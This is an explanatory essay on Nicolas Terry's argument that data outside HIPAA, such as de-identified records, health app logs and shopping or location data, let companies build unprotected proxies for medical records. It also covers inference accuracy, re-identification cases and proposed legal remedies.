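# Nicolas Terry's "Big Data Proxies and Health Privacy Exceptionalism": health data inferred outside medical privacy law

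## Terry's thesis and the structure of US health privacy law

Nicolas Terry's *Big Data Proxies and Health Privacy Exceptionalism* examines a gap in US privacy law. Federal rules protect the records that doctors, hospitals and health insurers keep about patients. Terry argues that a company can now build a working substitute for such a record by gathering data that the medical rules do not cover and analysing them in bulk. He calls this substitute a health data proxy. Because the proxy has so little legal protection, he predicts that the special status of health information will erode until US law protects it no better than most other personal data, which it hardly protects at all.

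Terry posted a draft of the article in September 2013, when he was Hall Render Professor of Law at Indiana University's law school in Indianapolis. His research was mostly on the overlap between medicine, law and information technology. Health Matrix, Case Western Reserve University's journal of law and medicine, published the article in volume 24 (2014). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, invited him to present it in Washington on 16 July 2014, according to Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *Professor Nicolas Terry Presents to FTC, IU Medical School* (2014).

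Terry writes that the existing rules protect conventional health data "exceptionally, if not exceptionally well", and he calls the model behind them appropriate and necessary. But he argues that even good rules for medical records lose much of their value once buyers can get health information from sources the rules don't cover. There are three such sources: records that were once covered by the medical rules and lawfully left them, data that patients gather themselves, and everyday data, such as purchases, that can indicate something about a person's health.

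Anyone can read the law to check whether the medical rules cover such data. The erosion is a forecast, so it is harder to establish. It could happen without a repeal if the medical rules became easy to avoid. Terry (2016), in *Big Data and Regulatory Arbitrage in Health Care*, calls this avoidance "regulatory arbitrage" and argues that data brokers, companies that collect and resell people's personal information, have learned to do in a lightly regulated setting what the medical rules would prohibit inside health care.

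### Whom HIPAA binds

The medical rules are those that federal regulators made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Barbara Evans, in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25* (2023), describes the Act as mainly an insurance statute. It is famous among doctors because of one regulation, the Privacy Rule, which took effect in 2003 and 2004 after a long and contentious rulemaking. Companion rules cover data security and notifying people of breaches.

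HIPAA binds "covered entities", which are health care providers, health insurers, and the clearinghouses that process claims between them. According to *AI Chatbots and Challenges of HIPAA Compliance for AI Developers and Vendors*, a provider is covered only if they transmit health information electronically in connection with a transaction that HIPAA covers, such as an insurance claim. A doctor who takes only cash and never bills electronically can therefore fall outside the definition.

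The rules also apply to a covered entity's contractors, or "business associates", when they handle the entity's data. In Evans's example, a law firm hired to defend a doctor in a malpractice suit must comply with the Privacy Rule while it handles the patient's file. Many businesses that most people would call health companies are not covered entities. Evans names sellers of fitness trackers and direct-to-consumer genetic tests, and drug and device makers that sell products but do not treat patients.

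These organisations must safeguard "protected health information", which is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, held by a covered entity or its business associate. Whether health information is protected therefore depends largely on who holds it. If a clinic records that a woman has type 2 diabetes, the entry is protected health information, and the clinic may disclose it only as the Privacy Rule allows. But if an online retailer with no pharmacy notices that she buys glucose test strips every month and tags her account "diabetic", HIPAA does not apply to the retailer, even though it holds the same diagnosis, perhaps with the same accuracy.

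Conversely, as *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data* points out, information that does not look medical comes under HIPAA once a covered entity collects it and uses it in a way that relates to health. The Health IT Policy Committee's *Report of the December 5, 2014 Virtual Hearing on Health Big Data* (2014), the record of a hearing by a group of federal advisers, includes a good example. Parkland, a hospital system in Dallas, was predicting which heart failure patients would need readmission, partly from the number of home addresses each patient had reported in the past year. In Parkland's files, this count is health information under federal law, but a data broker could hold the same count without owing the patient anything under HIPAA.

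### A separate law for each industry

Lawyers call this arrangement sectoral. Nahra (2020), in *Healthcare in the National Privacy Law Debate*, sorts US privacy statutes into those that regulate an industry, such as health care, financial services or education, and those that regulate a practice, such as telemarketing or gathering data from children. No general statute covers what they leave out. Congress had still not passed one by early 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Digital Diagnosis* (2025).

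The United States more than once came close to protecting personal data regardless of who held it. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a code of fair information practice for all computerised records, public and private. Congress took up the idea the next year, but the Privacy Act of 1974 governs only personal information that federal agencies collect. In 1994 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health policy, recommended that health data be confidential whoever holds them. Had Congress followed that advice, the retailer's "diabetic" tag and the clinic's entry would have had the same legal status. Congress instead tied protection to the holder when it passed HIPAA two years later.

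HIPAA's origins and timing help to explain the choice. The authority to write privacy standards was part of a programme of "administrative simplification", meant to cut the cost of health care paperwork, and providers, insurers and clearinghouses are the organisations that exchange that paperwork. Evans cites a 2017 article in which Terry observes that HIPAA took a "pre-IT" approach to data, at a time when people expected electronic health records but could barely see any.

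Terry (2012), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in the Age of Big Data*, made two complaints about sectoral law. The first is that legislators draw the sector too narrowly, which they could fix by covering more entities, such as fitness-tracker companies. The second is that health-related data circulate far beyond anything one could sensibly call a health care sector, so a sectoral rule will always miss some of them, however many entities it covers. The proxy argument of 2013 rests on the second complaint, because it extends to data held by businesses such as supermarkets, which no plausible list of health businesses would include.

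The holder-based approach does have an advantage, because organizations can more easily tell whether the law covers them. At the 2014 hearing one adviser, Linda Kloss, wondered about designating "covered data" that would stay protected in anyone's hands. Steve Downs of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, answered that the line would be difficult to draw, since even a credit score can support inferences about whether someone takes their medication. A lender, unlike a hospital, may have no idea that its files count as health data. But the holder-based approach is also unclear at the edge of the health sector. Terry's 2016 chapter describes patients, providers and policymakers struggling with "costly indeterminacy" over when the law protects health data that have moved outside the traditional regimes.

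### Collection, disclosure and use

Privacy rules also differ in when they apply, which matters as much to Terry's thesis as whom they bind. For example, a man might fill a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, at a pharmacy.

An upstream rule limits the collection of data. It might forbid the pharmacy to record the man's name beside the drug for any purpose except dispensing and billing. A downstream rule applies once the record exists and limits what the pharmacy does with it. It might require the pharmacy to keep the record secure and forbid it to send the record to his employer without his permission. A point-of-use rule forbids a particular decision. It might bar an insurer from charging him more because he takes metformin, whether the insurer learned of the drug from the pharmacy, a broker or his own posts online.

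HIPAA mainly regulates health data downstream, after it has been collected, a point Terry had been making for years before the proxies article. He and Tracy Gunter noted in *The Emergence of National Electronic Health Record Architectures* (2005) that the privacy regulations place no limits on the collection of health data. The regulations contain a "minimum necessary" rule, under which a covered entity should use or disclose no more data than the task requires, but the rule does not apply to treatment or to disclosures that the law compels. Public health bodies, police and courts can also receive data under broad permissions. Terry made the same point about collection in his 2012 essay, writing that HIPAA gives increasingly robust protection against unauthorised use by a narrow set of traditional holders but does "almost nothing" about collection.

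The Privacy Rule also limits how a covered entity uses data internally. Those limits are not a point-of-use rule in the sense above, because they bind only the covered entity, whereas a point-of-use rule would bind any insurer or employer regardless of where it got the data.

Now suppose the pharmacy obeys every rule, and the man with the metformin prescription also buys test strips from the online retailer. A marketing company that wants to find people with diabetes buys the retailer's customer list. The pharmacy has disclosed nothing, so nobody has broken a downstream duty. The marketer never needed the pharmacy's record. An upstream limit on what the retailer may collect would have got in the way, and so would a ban on the marketer's intended use, but HIPAA contains neither. A downstream rule can only guard a record against leaving its holder, and a proxy comes into being without any record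 leaving. (The pharmacy's own data can also travel. The Century Foundation's *Strengthening Protection of Patient Medical Data* describes a large trade in pharmacy, laboratory and insurance data, which HIPAA permits once the patient's name is gone.)

Both alternatives have problems. Upstream rules often rely on consent, but a shopper who agrees to let a store log his purchases cannot easily foresee what an analyst will infer from them, so his agreement is a poor substitute for consent to those inferences. *Derived Data*, an essay in the Yale Law & Policy Review, is about facts of this kind, which the person does not know about himself and someone else extracts by statistical analysis across several sources.

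Point-of-use rules avoid the difficulty, and the United States already has some. One participant in the 2014 hearing cited the rule that health insurers may not turn people away for pre-existing conditions. Another, Mark Savage of the National Partnership for Women and Families, said that a person's vaccination record could support a public education campaign or a targeted increase in insurance premiums. A limit on collection would block both uses, while a point-of-use rule could block only the premium increase, if someone could find out how the insurer set its prices.

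### What makes health exceptional

Health privacy exceptionalism is the policy of protecting health information more strongly than most other personal data. Terry wants to keep this policy, though people in health law often use the word "exceptionalism" as a criticism. For example, an article by Suzanne Rivera in the same volume of Health Matrix as Terry's paper is subtitled "Research Exceptionalism Is Bad Medicine".

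Evans shows that medical privacy law is exceptional mainly because it places duties on whoever handles the data, not because it gives patients more control. The leading theory of privacy, online and off, treats it as a person's right to control information about themselves, which in practice means notice and consent. Medical privacy law is older, and Evans traces it back to Hippocrates. Under this model, the doctor has to act as a trustee because a sick person may be unable to protect their own privacy by vetting each disclosure. The Privacy Rule has annoyed many ethicists by following this model closely. Evans counts more than twenty legal pathways by which others may gain access to a patient's information without consent.

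If the exception consists of these duties, proxies are a harder problem than a simple gap in coverage. The duties arise from a relationship, such as the one between doctor and patient. A broker who infers a stranger's diabetes from receipts has no relationship to base such duties on, so extending the medical model to brokers would take more than adding them to the list of covered entities.

Terry explained why he thinks health is special at a House subcommittee hearing in July 2016, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *The Disrupter Series* (2017). He said that Americans have a deep-rooted cultural expectation of health privacy and that the professions are committed to it, in part because health data seem particularly open to discriminatory and other harmful uses. Doctors, he said, rightly reassure their patients every day that the law enforces confidentiality. But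 the same or similar data on a phone are usually in what he called a "HIPAA-free zone", subject to a few state laws and, in the most egregious cases, to the FTC's power over unfair practices.

Federal advisers agreed with Terry about the extent of the unprotected zone. The Health IT Policy Committee's *Health Big Data Recommendations* (2015) found that HIPAA does not regulate much of the health-related information that people now generate. This finding supports Terry's reading of the law but does not test his forecast, because a large unprotected zone could exist for years beside a protected one without weakening it.

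Exceptionalism also affects how legislators write other privacy laws, because they can treat health as already covered by its own statute. The American Health Law Association notes that general state privacy laws exempt information already governed by a state's medical privacy law, as well as data from federally regulated research. The first exemption makes sense for hospitals, which would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules for the same file. But it keeps the old boundary around medical records and leaves the retailer's "diabetic" tag to the state's general privacy law. In states without such a law, there is little oversight of the tag except by the FTC.

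## Three routes by which ordinary data become health data

A company that wants to find people with diabetes can use three kinds of data outside medical privacy rules, which Terry calls "laundered" HIPAA data, patient-curated data and medically inflected data. *HIPAA v. Dobbs* (Bach and Terry 2023), an article on medical privacy after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, describes how data brokers mix all three. Brokers who obey the law usually cannot get hospital records, so they start with de-identified records, data from public health agencies and card purchases of health products. They add phone locations and data from apps, search engines and web trackers, then sell the combined files or predictions drawn from them.

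### Laundered HIPAA data

This route starts with an ordinary medical record made by a clinic, pharmacy or insurer bound by HIPAA. The holder may release the record once it has been de-identified by one of two methods set out in the regulation. The current text is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

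Under one method, called Safe Harbor, the holder deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, IP addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The holder keeps only the year from dates, so an admission on 18 May 1996 becomes "1996". It also cuts ZIP codes to their first three digits, or replaces those digits with 000 if the area they cover has 20,000 people or fewer. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

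Under the other method, an expert in statistics must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even using other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. According to HHS, the federal health department, a holder with such a finding may disclose the information in any form, so a file can keep exact dates or full ZIP codes.

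De-identification produces a record with no name on it, such as one for a woman born in 1961 who has type 2 diabetes, takes metformin and went into hospital twice in 2024. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI Under HIPAA*, a law firm's note, explains that HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of such data because they no longer count as protected health information. The holder can therefore sell them, and much of the trade that The Century Foundation describes happens automatically after a person receives care.

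The regulation is stricter about partly de-identified files called "limited data sets", which omit names and street addresses but keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. Recipients must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. Buyers of fully de-identified files do not have to sign one, on the theory that they could not identify anyone.

Terry (2017) doubts that theory in *Regulatory Disruption and Arbitrage in Health-Care Data Protection*. He warns that "data triangulation may defeat any de-identification", meaning that a buyer can match the nameless file against other files until only one person fits.

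The standard example is William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. A state agency that bought health insurance for public employees had given researchers hospital data that omitted names but included birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. Six people on it shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She found his hospital record and mailed it to his office.

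Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the case was far from typical. The voter roll listed 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000, so an unregistered man in Weld's ZIP code could have shared his birthday. About 174 men of Weld's age lived in that ZIP code, and Barth-Jones calculates that the chance of none of the others having the same birthday was only about 62%. News coverage made the match certain because it had given the hospital, the dates, the tests and the diagnosis. Someone looking for an ordinary patient would not know these details, or even whether the patient was in the file.

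The file also predated the Privacy Rule, whose drafters had Sweeney's work in mind when they wrote the de-identification standard. Barth-Jones estimates that under Safe Harbor, a search for Weld would have turned up about 7,300 men. He also cites a 2011 test in which a government team used an expensive commercial database to try to identify the people in about 15,000 records. The hospital system checked the team's matches and found that two were correct, or 0.013% of the records.

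This is a strong case for the Safe Harbor checklist, but it is weaker for files that an expert has approved, because they can keep the dates and places that the checklist removes. Weld was easy to identify because the press had reported when and where he was hospitalized. Phone location data can now reveal the same about people who have never been in the news. An expert who assessed a file before its buyer acquired such data would have underestimated the risk, and the regulation does not require the expert to reassess it.

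A buyer can also profit from de-identified records without identifying anybody in them. The records show which ages, regions and drugs go with which diagnoses, and an analyst can apply those patterns to a list of named shoppers. In *Emergent Medical Data*, Marks (2021) raises a similar worry that technology companies with hospital data-sharing deals could use what they learn from patients' records to make inferences about the users of their email services and smart speakers. Low re-identification rates do not protect against this, because a company can infer the health of people who are not in the medical records.

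### Patient-curated data

Patients also move health data outside HIPAA's protection themselves. They download lab results, enter blood sugar readings, record their periods or wear a heart rate monitor. An app stores and charts this data, and the resulting record can be more detailed than the doctor's file.

If the man with the metformin prescription downloads his pharmacy history into an ordinary diabetes app, HIPAA still protects the pharmacy's copy but not the app's. Terry points out that data also travel in the opposite direction. If the man sends his app readings to his doctor, the doctor's copy becomes protected health information, but the app's company can keep using its copy as before.

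Period trackers are the best-known case. An estimated 50 million women use them, according to Bach and Terry, and a prosecutor could subpoena the data to learn when a woman last menstruated. Some apps, such as Planned Parenthood's Spot On, store everything on the phone, which keeps the data from brokers but doesn't protect it if the police have the phone.

Chatbots have widened this route. *A Health Privacy Check-Up*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), finds that people increasingly use generative AI to manage their health and often wrongly assume that HIPAA covers what they tell it. A chatbot company must comply with HIPAA when a hospital hires it to answer patients' questions, but generally not when a patient pastes blood test results into its public chatbot.

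A tracker has fields for particular facts, but a conversation with a chatbot is more like the history a doctor takes. People explain when the pain started, what they have tried and what they are afraid of, and they mention many details that seem unrelated. Marks gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor that she feels blessed to have her dog. The doctor would probably leave the religious language out of the chart, but software might treat it as a sign of diabetes, for reasons explained below. A chatbot company already has the whole conversation as text.

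This route depends on the patient's cooperation, so the data are patchy. People forget to log things, enter them wrongly or give up after a month. They can also withdraw their data. After the abortion ruling, Google said it would make it easier for Fitbit users to delete their menstruation logs. A company that relied only on what people chose to record would learn mostly about those who were diligent or worried.

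### Medically inflected data

HIPAA never covered the third kind of data. People create it by shopping, searching and carrying a phone, and others can infer something about their health from it only because of what they bought, typed or visited.

Ordinary data sometimes reveal health information with almost no analysis, as with regular orders of glucose test strips or weekly visits to an addiction clinic. The Consumer Federation of America reports that advertisers and brokers buy location data from apps, cars and wearable devices that reveal visits to mental health facilities, abortion clinics and addiction treatment centres. Bach and Terry describe a marketing company hired in 2015 to reach "abortion-minded women". It drew virtual boundaries around clinics, captured the identifying codes of phones that crossed them, and sent those phones advertisements about alternatives to abortion. When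 a draft of the Supreme Court's abortion ruling leaked in 2022, unnamed companies asked a broker for data on phones that had visited clinics along the border between Illinois and Missouri.

Acxiom, one of hundreds of data brokers, tracks up to 10,000 attributes of 2.5 billion people, according to a press investigation that Marks cites. Many of these attributes relate to health only when someone combines them.

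The American retailer Target provides the most famous example of combining them. As Marks tells it, in 2002 the company's analysts worked out which customers were probably pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, mineral supplements and cotton balls. Plenty of people who are not pregnant buy all three, but the analysts were looking for a pattern that was more common among pregnant customers. The story is good evidence that a big retailer made such predictions, but not that the predictions were usually right, though it is often told that way. People retell the correct guesses and don't hear about the nappy coupons sent to customers who weren't pregnant.

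In December 2013 the Wall Street Journal quoted Terry in an article headed "Data Mining to Recruit Sick People". He said big data "essentially can operate in a HIPAA-free zone", a phrase he used again before Congress in 2016. His law school, Indiana University Robert H. McKinney School of Law, reported the remark in *Professor Terry Talks about "Medically Infected Data" in WSJ Article* (2013), which misquoted his word "inflected" as "infected". Terry was right about the law, but his remark leaves open how much a company in that zone can find out.

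Even obvious clues about a person's health can mislead. A man may buy test strips for his mother, and a phone that is at an addiction clinic eight hours a day probably belongs to an employee.

### How well inference works

Marks uses the term "emergent medical data" for health information that AI infers from data with no obvious connection to health. This is narrower than Terry's category. A diagnosis of diabetes based on somebody's choice of words would be emergent, but one based on test strips would hardly qualify, because test strips are medically inflected.

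Marks describes the process in five steps:

1. The analyst collects everyday data from a group of people, together with facts about their health.
2. A program learns which patterns in the everyday data go with which conditions.
3. The analyst collects the same sort of everyday data from a second group, whose health is unknown.
4. The program looks for the learned patterns in the second group and assigns conditions to its members.
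5. Someone uses the results, for example to choose who sees an advertisement or to rank people by risk.

Terry calls a 2019 study by Raina Merchant and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania a landmark. They recruited patients of an urban hospital system who agreed to share both their medical records and their Facebook posts, and kept the 999 who had written more than 500 words. That gave them about 950,000 posts and 20 million words. Software turned each person's writing into a list of 700 numbers. The team then tried to predict 21 conditions from the language alone, from demographics (age, sex and race) alone, and from both.

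The team scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gets 0.5, and the team counted anything above 0.7 as a strong prediction. Predictions of diabetes, high blood pressure and pregnancy passed 0.7 with at least some of the models. Those of obesity, alcoholism and sexually transmitted diseases passed 0.6. Psychosis and substance use disorders were harder to predict, though the models still beat chance. The words associated with diabetes included "God", "pray" and "Lord", so software might flag the patient who writes that she feels blessed to have her dog.

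These results show that ordinary writing carries some information about health. However, a high score for pregnancy may depend little on the Facebook posts, because age and sex alone rule out most people. The participants were also patients of one hospital system who wrote a lot and were willing to share it, so the results may not apply to other people. Language models have improved so much since 2019 that the study's scores are a poor guide to what software can now extract from the same posts, though even better software can't detect a condition that leaves no trace in what a person writes.

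The Pennsylvania team also had real diagnoses to learn from, which most companies lack. Marks compares two efforts to predict suicide. Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used 5,167 medical records and reached an AUC of 0.82 for suicide attempts a week away and 0.75 for those about two years away. Facebook, which had no medical records, began with posts that users had reported as worrying. When a moderator responded by, for example, sending the police to check on someone, Facebook treated that decision as a sign of high risk and trained its software on the post. Software trained this way learns to find posts like the ones that alarmed moderators. Some of the people who wrote them will have been suicidal, but Facebook could not determine how many with this method.

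Marks concludes that there is "little evidence" that such profiling works against the public health problems its promoters want to use it for, including suicide, gun violence, opioid addiction and epidemics. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to track influenza through people's searches, but it proved ineffective, and Google shut it down. Marks does mention that journalists credited an algorithm called BlueDot with the first warning of the coronavirus in Wuhan, but one successful warning doesn't show that the method is reliable.

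Terry can call the Pennsylvania study's models impressive and still be sceptical about health benefits, because a model can predict diagnoses better than chance without anyone having shown that acting on its predictions makes people healthier. Companies that sell to sick people can use the predictions even without evidence of a health benefit.

### What a mostly wrong list is good for

An invented example shows how a proxy can be valuable and unreliable at once. Suppose that 2% of people have some condition. A broker's proxy catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a population of 100,000 the results would be:

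| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Do not have it | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,400 people on the broker's list, 1,600 (about 14%) have the condition. The list is wrong about the other 86% because healthy people are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber all the sick. This example is generous, since a yes-or-no flag with these error rates has an AUC of 0.85, well above the level that Merchant's team called strong.

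A marketer would still find the list useful, because people on it are seven times as likely to have the condition as people picked at random. Reaching 1,600 patients would take 80,000 leaflets posted at random but only 11,400 posted to people on the list, and each wrong guess wastes only one leaflet. A doctor could not treat anyone based on such a list. So whether a proxy can stand in for a medical record, as Terry says it can, depends on who is buying it and how serious a mistake would be for them.

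An insurer or landlord who turned away everyone on the list would avoid 1,600 people with the condition and reject 9,800 without it. That might still be profitable, since the 9,800 bear most of the loss. Marks gives similar examples of harm from false inferences: a doctor may withhold painkillers from a patient whom software has wrongly marked as a likely addict, and police may turn up at the home of someone who was never suicidal. The people harmed may never learn why they were treated this way.

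Exposure is different because the information revealed has to be true. For example, phone data showing that a woman visited an abortion clinic puts her in danger because it is accurate.

The fear that someone will infer health information can cause harm even if no one does. Bach and Terry expect some women to avoid doctors and delete useful health apps because they cannot tell who will see the data. They cite research that found Hispanic people were less likely to have an annual check-up when immigration enforcement in their state increased. EPIC's *Beyond HIPAA* (2026) likewise treats weak privacy protection as a cause of worse health.

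For buyers who need accuracy, the actual medical record is still better than a proxy, and HIPAA doesn't always keep it from them. Bach and Terry report on a study of about 120 women whom Tennessee prosecuted for harming a fetus by using drugs during pregnancy. The researchers obtained complete court files for 63 of the women. In 57 of those files, the evidence included details that had clearly come from medical tests or conversations with medical staff. Only three cases rested entirely on non-medical sources.

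## Terry's remedy and the objections to it

Terry's main remedy is a law that limits what anyone may collect about a person, in addition to the existing limits on what hospitals and insurers may disclose. He proposes it in the conclusion of his September 2013 draft, which the law blog post *Safe Hands?* (2013) quotes at length. The draft also mentions a slower remedy, making health profiles less worth buying.

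### The case for limits on collection

A company can build a proxy without touching a medical record, so larger fines for hospitals that leak records would not change what a supermarket can sell. Terry concludes that defenders of health privacy cannot rely on "status quo arguments". They need a better defence of treating health data specially, and new rules that restrict the collection of the data used to build proxies.

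Terry wants these rules to apply broadly, without the narrow limits that sectoral laws place on who must comply. If such a reform fails, he writes, HIPAA's protection will still be exceptional but "too small to care about".

HIPAA can't stop proxies. To explain why they should be stopped, Terry turns to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics. They hold that we should defer to people's autonomous wishes "not to be observed, touched, intruded on", and that the right to authorise access is basic.

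The premise suits some kinds of collection better than others. A marketer who captures the codes of phones outside an abortion clinic is plainly observing people who would not want to be observed. But a retailer that infers a pregnancy from lotion and cotton balls has seen only what it sold the customer. Most customers expect a shop to know that, and are more likely to object to the inference. To cover the retailer, Terry needs to add that a right to withhold a fact includes some right to stop others from inferring it. That may be true, at least when a company draws such inferences about millions of people and sells the results, but Beauchamp and Childress's words do not establish it.

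In the draft, Terry also responds to the consultancy McKinsey, which wanted the health industry to move from "protect" to "share, with protections" in its attitude to patient data. McKinsey suggested simplifying consent procedures and making sharing the default. Terry replies that the protections on offer fall far short of what is necessary and of what patients have come to expect. This is a good argument for medical records, since patients confide in doctors on the understanding that doctors keep secrets. It is weaker against data brokers, because nobody promised shoppers confidentiality.

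He adds that McKinsey itself expected privacy objections, and quotes its finding that many stakeholders were more afraid of releasing data than hopeful about what they could learn from it. But the quoted passage is about doctors and manufacturers who worry about scrutiny and lawsuits, so it is poor evidence of what patients want.

Terry expected a political fight over regulation and thought privacy advocates might lose it. Federal agencies were increasingly using big data for decisions and surveillance, and he suspected that they would find it "politically or psychologically difficult" to regulate companies for doing the same. Five major privacy reports published by branches of the federal government between 2012 and 2014 are some evidence against this, since all five favoured more regulation of data brokers. When Terry compared them in 2015, he found that their proposals differed widely.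 Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law fits his forecast, but disagreement about how to regulate could explain it just as well as the government's own use of big data could.

### Whether health would stay special

If almost any data can go into a health proxy, a law that restricts the inputs has to cover almost all personal data. Such a general privacy law would make health less special. The autonomy premise also supports a general law, because people may be just as unwilling to have strangers observe their debts or their religion as their health. Terry's draft includes a parallel from finance. Julie Brill, then a member of the FTC, had described new lenders that could sidestep the rules on credit reporting because they analysed applicants' social networks instead of using traditional credit reports.

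Terry could answer that "exceptional" can mean either that health data have strong protection or that they have stronger protection than other data. A general law would narrow the gap by protecting other data better, whereas Terry fears that health data will lose protection until they have no more than the rest. In his 2017 article, Terry gives a reason to think that a general law would help prevent this. When each industry has its own rules, opponents can portray the strictest ones as outliers and target them for "reform". HIPAA would look less like an outlier if supermarkets and app companies also had serious duties.

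A general law can also give health data extra protection. Bach and Terry supported one such bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. It would have covered most data and most holders, with extra rules for sensitive data, including information about a health condition or treatment. A hospital that complied with HIPAA would have satisfied most of the bill's requirements.

However, someone would still have to decide which data are sensitive. A broker's "diabetic" tag would surely qualify, but Pasquale (2014), in *Redescribing Health Privacy*, gives a harder case. Some brokers assume that a childless man is overweight if he shops for clothes online, spends a lot on cable TV and drives a minivan. Treating every minivan purchase as sensitive health data would be absurd. A legislature could give ordinary protection to the purchase and extra protection to the inference about his weight,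 but the extra protection would begin only after collection, so it would not be the upstream rule that Terry asked for.

Terry's later essay *Chasing Technology for 25 Years* (2021) contains a reason for exceptionalism that is more specific to health. He writes that the common law came to protect medical confidences in the mid-twentieth century because clinical care and public health needed people to disclose information. A patient who hides an infection out of fear goes untreated and may pass it on. This reason does not cover most purchases, since society has no similar need for people to tell a supermarket what they eat, but it does cover some uses of apps and search engines. Pasquale asks what would happen to public health if people became too scared to search for the symptoms of bird flu.

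### Removing the reason to profile

Terry's slower remedy is to reduce discrimination, so that buyers have less use for health profiles. He gives two American laws as examples. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) prohibits health insurers from acquiring genetic data to make decisions about individual applicants. Bach and Terry note that it also prohibits employers from requesting, requiring or buying such data. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires health insurers to accept applicants and renew their policies, and broadly bans them from excluding pre-existing conditions.

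GINA partly limits collection, because it keeps genetic information away from insurers and employers. The Affordable Care Act instead makes health information less valuable to insurers, because an insurer that has to accept someone with diabetes gains less by knowing about it in advance.

Pasquale describes a couple whom the later law would have helped. Walter and Paula Shelton of Louisiana were in their fifties when they applied for health insurance. Paula had taken an antidepressant to help her sleep and occasionally a blood pressure drug for swollen ankles. Humana turned the couple down because of these prescriptions, and they could not find another insurer.

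HIPAA covered the prescription data, but it allowed insurers to require applicants' permission to see the data as a condition of enrolment. Pasquale thinks some insurers probably obtained such data this way. If so, a right to authorise access does little for people who must sign to get insurance, while a ban on rejecting them helps even if they sign.

But even with such bans, insurers have a strong reason to avoid the most expensive patients, because five per cent of patients account for nearly half of health care costs. Pasquale suggests that insurers could do so by offering narrow networks of doctors. He also predicts that the avoidance of sick people will move from insurance to hiring and credit. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so they would prefer workers who are rarely ill. Some credit card companies had already cut customers' credit after they paid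 for marriage therapy, because the companies' data linked such payments to depression and job loss. Neither GINA nor the Affordable Care Act covers life insurance.

Marketers are an even harder problem for this remedy because they want to find sick people. Recruiters for obesity drug trials paid for the analysis of men with minivans. A law against rejecting overweight people would not make that analysis less useful to them.

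Terry and Coughlin (2021), in *A Virtuous Circle*, develop the idea into a general theory, in which the need for health data protection should fall as a country prohibits health discrimination and approaches universal access to care. Privacy would still have value, they say, but exposure would matter less. Véliz, in *Medical Privacy and Big Data*, similarly presents the risks to medical data as a further reason for public universal health coverage. These reforms would be good for patients, but they are an odd way to defend exceptionalism, since their success would remove much of the need for special protection. Terry had already noticed this with genetics, writing in his draft that some arguments for special genetic privacy seem less urgent now that the Affordable Care Act exists.

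Bach and Terry apply the theory in reverse to abortion. After the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, many women lost access to care and came to need privacy urgently. Their example also suggests a danger in relaxing privacy rules when exposure seems harmless, because a new law can suddenly make old information dangerous, and nobody can recall the copies that companies have already sold.

### The cost to research and care

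Critics of strict privacy rules argue that the use of health data has large benefits. Price and Cohen (2019), in *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data*, warn that attempts to reduce privacy risks also have drawbacks for patients and the health system. The legal scholar Omri Ben Shahar lists better medical treatment among the benefits of data analytics, and complains that privacy law focuses on harm to the people the data describe and neglects effects on society.

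Evans makes the most detailed case for sharing medical data without consent. She focuses on AI tools that help doctors make decisions, which tend to work best for white men treated at leading academic hospitals. Better tools need data from a wider range of patients, and requiring consent can make that data harder to collect. If patients at a rural clinic sign consent forms less often than patients at a teaching hospital, for example, developers will have too few rural cases to train on. The Privacy Rule already allows several ways to share data without consent, but Evans says the people who control the data hesitate to use them because the rule gives patients weak protection in place of consent. She wants to strengthen that protection and keep these options available.

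Evans also thinks consent protects people poorly, and that a legal duty on a company to behave well protects them better than permission to deal with an irresponsible one. This poses a difficulty for Terry's 2013 argument, which uses a premise about the right to authorise access to defend HIPAA, a system built on duties.

Much of the conflict disappears if the new limits apply only outside health care, because Evans is defending the flow of data from hospitals and insurers. But the broad law Terry called for in 2013 would cover hospitals unless Congress exempted them, and that exemption would bring back some of the line-drawing Terry wanted to avoid.

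Terry concedes in his abstract that freer movement of data may be good for health care, though he doubts it will be good for health privacy. By 2017 he was arguing that special protection could accommodate the demand for data, and that privacy and data sharing are not simple opposites. One reason to agree, which Pasquale gives, is that patients who distrust a database may refuse to join it, so strong privacy rules can produce more data for research. That is plausible for apps and voluntary studies, but it does not help with data that researchers can already obtain without asking patients, which are the data Evans cares about.

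Limits on collection would also prevent useful inferences from everyday data. This loss seems modest for now, since Marks found little evidence that such profiling helps with problems like suicide or epidemics. But the methods are improving quickly, and new ones would be hard to test if nobody may gather the data. In *Data Privacy in the Time of Plague*, Schmit, Larson and Kum (2021) found that comprehensive state privacy laws could both promote and hinder public health. The wording of any exceptions for research would therefore matter a great deal.

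### Limits on use

Pasquale agrees with Terry that HIPAA misses much of the problem, but he puts more weight on point-of-use rules, which would prohibit using certain data for certain decisions. Health data could then not affect hiring or basic banking, and people could mention an illness online without wondering whether it might raise their credit card interest rate.

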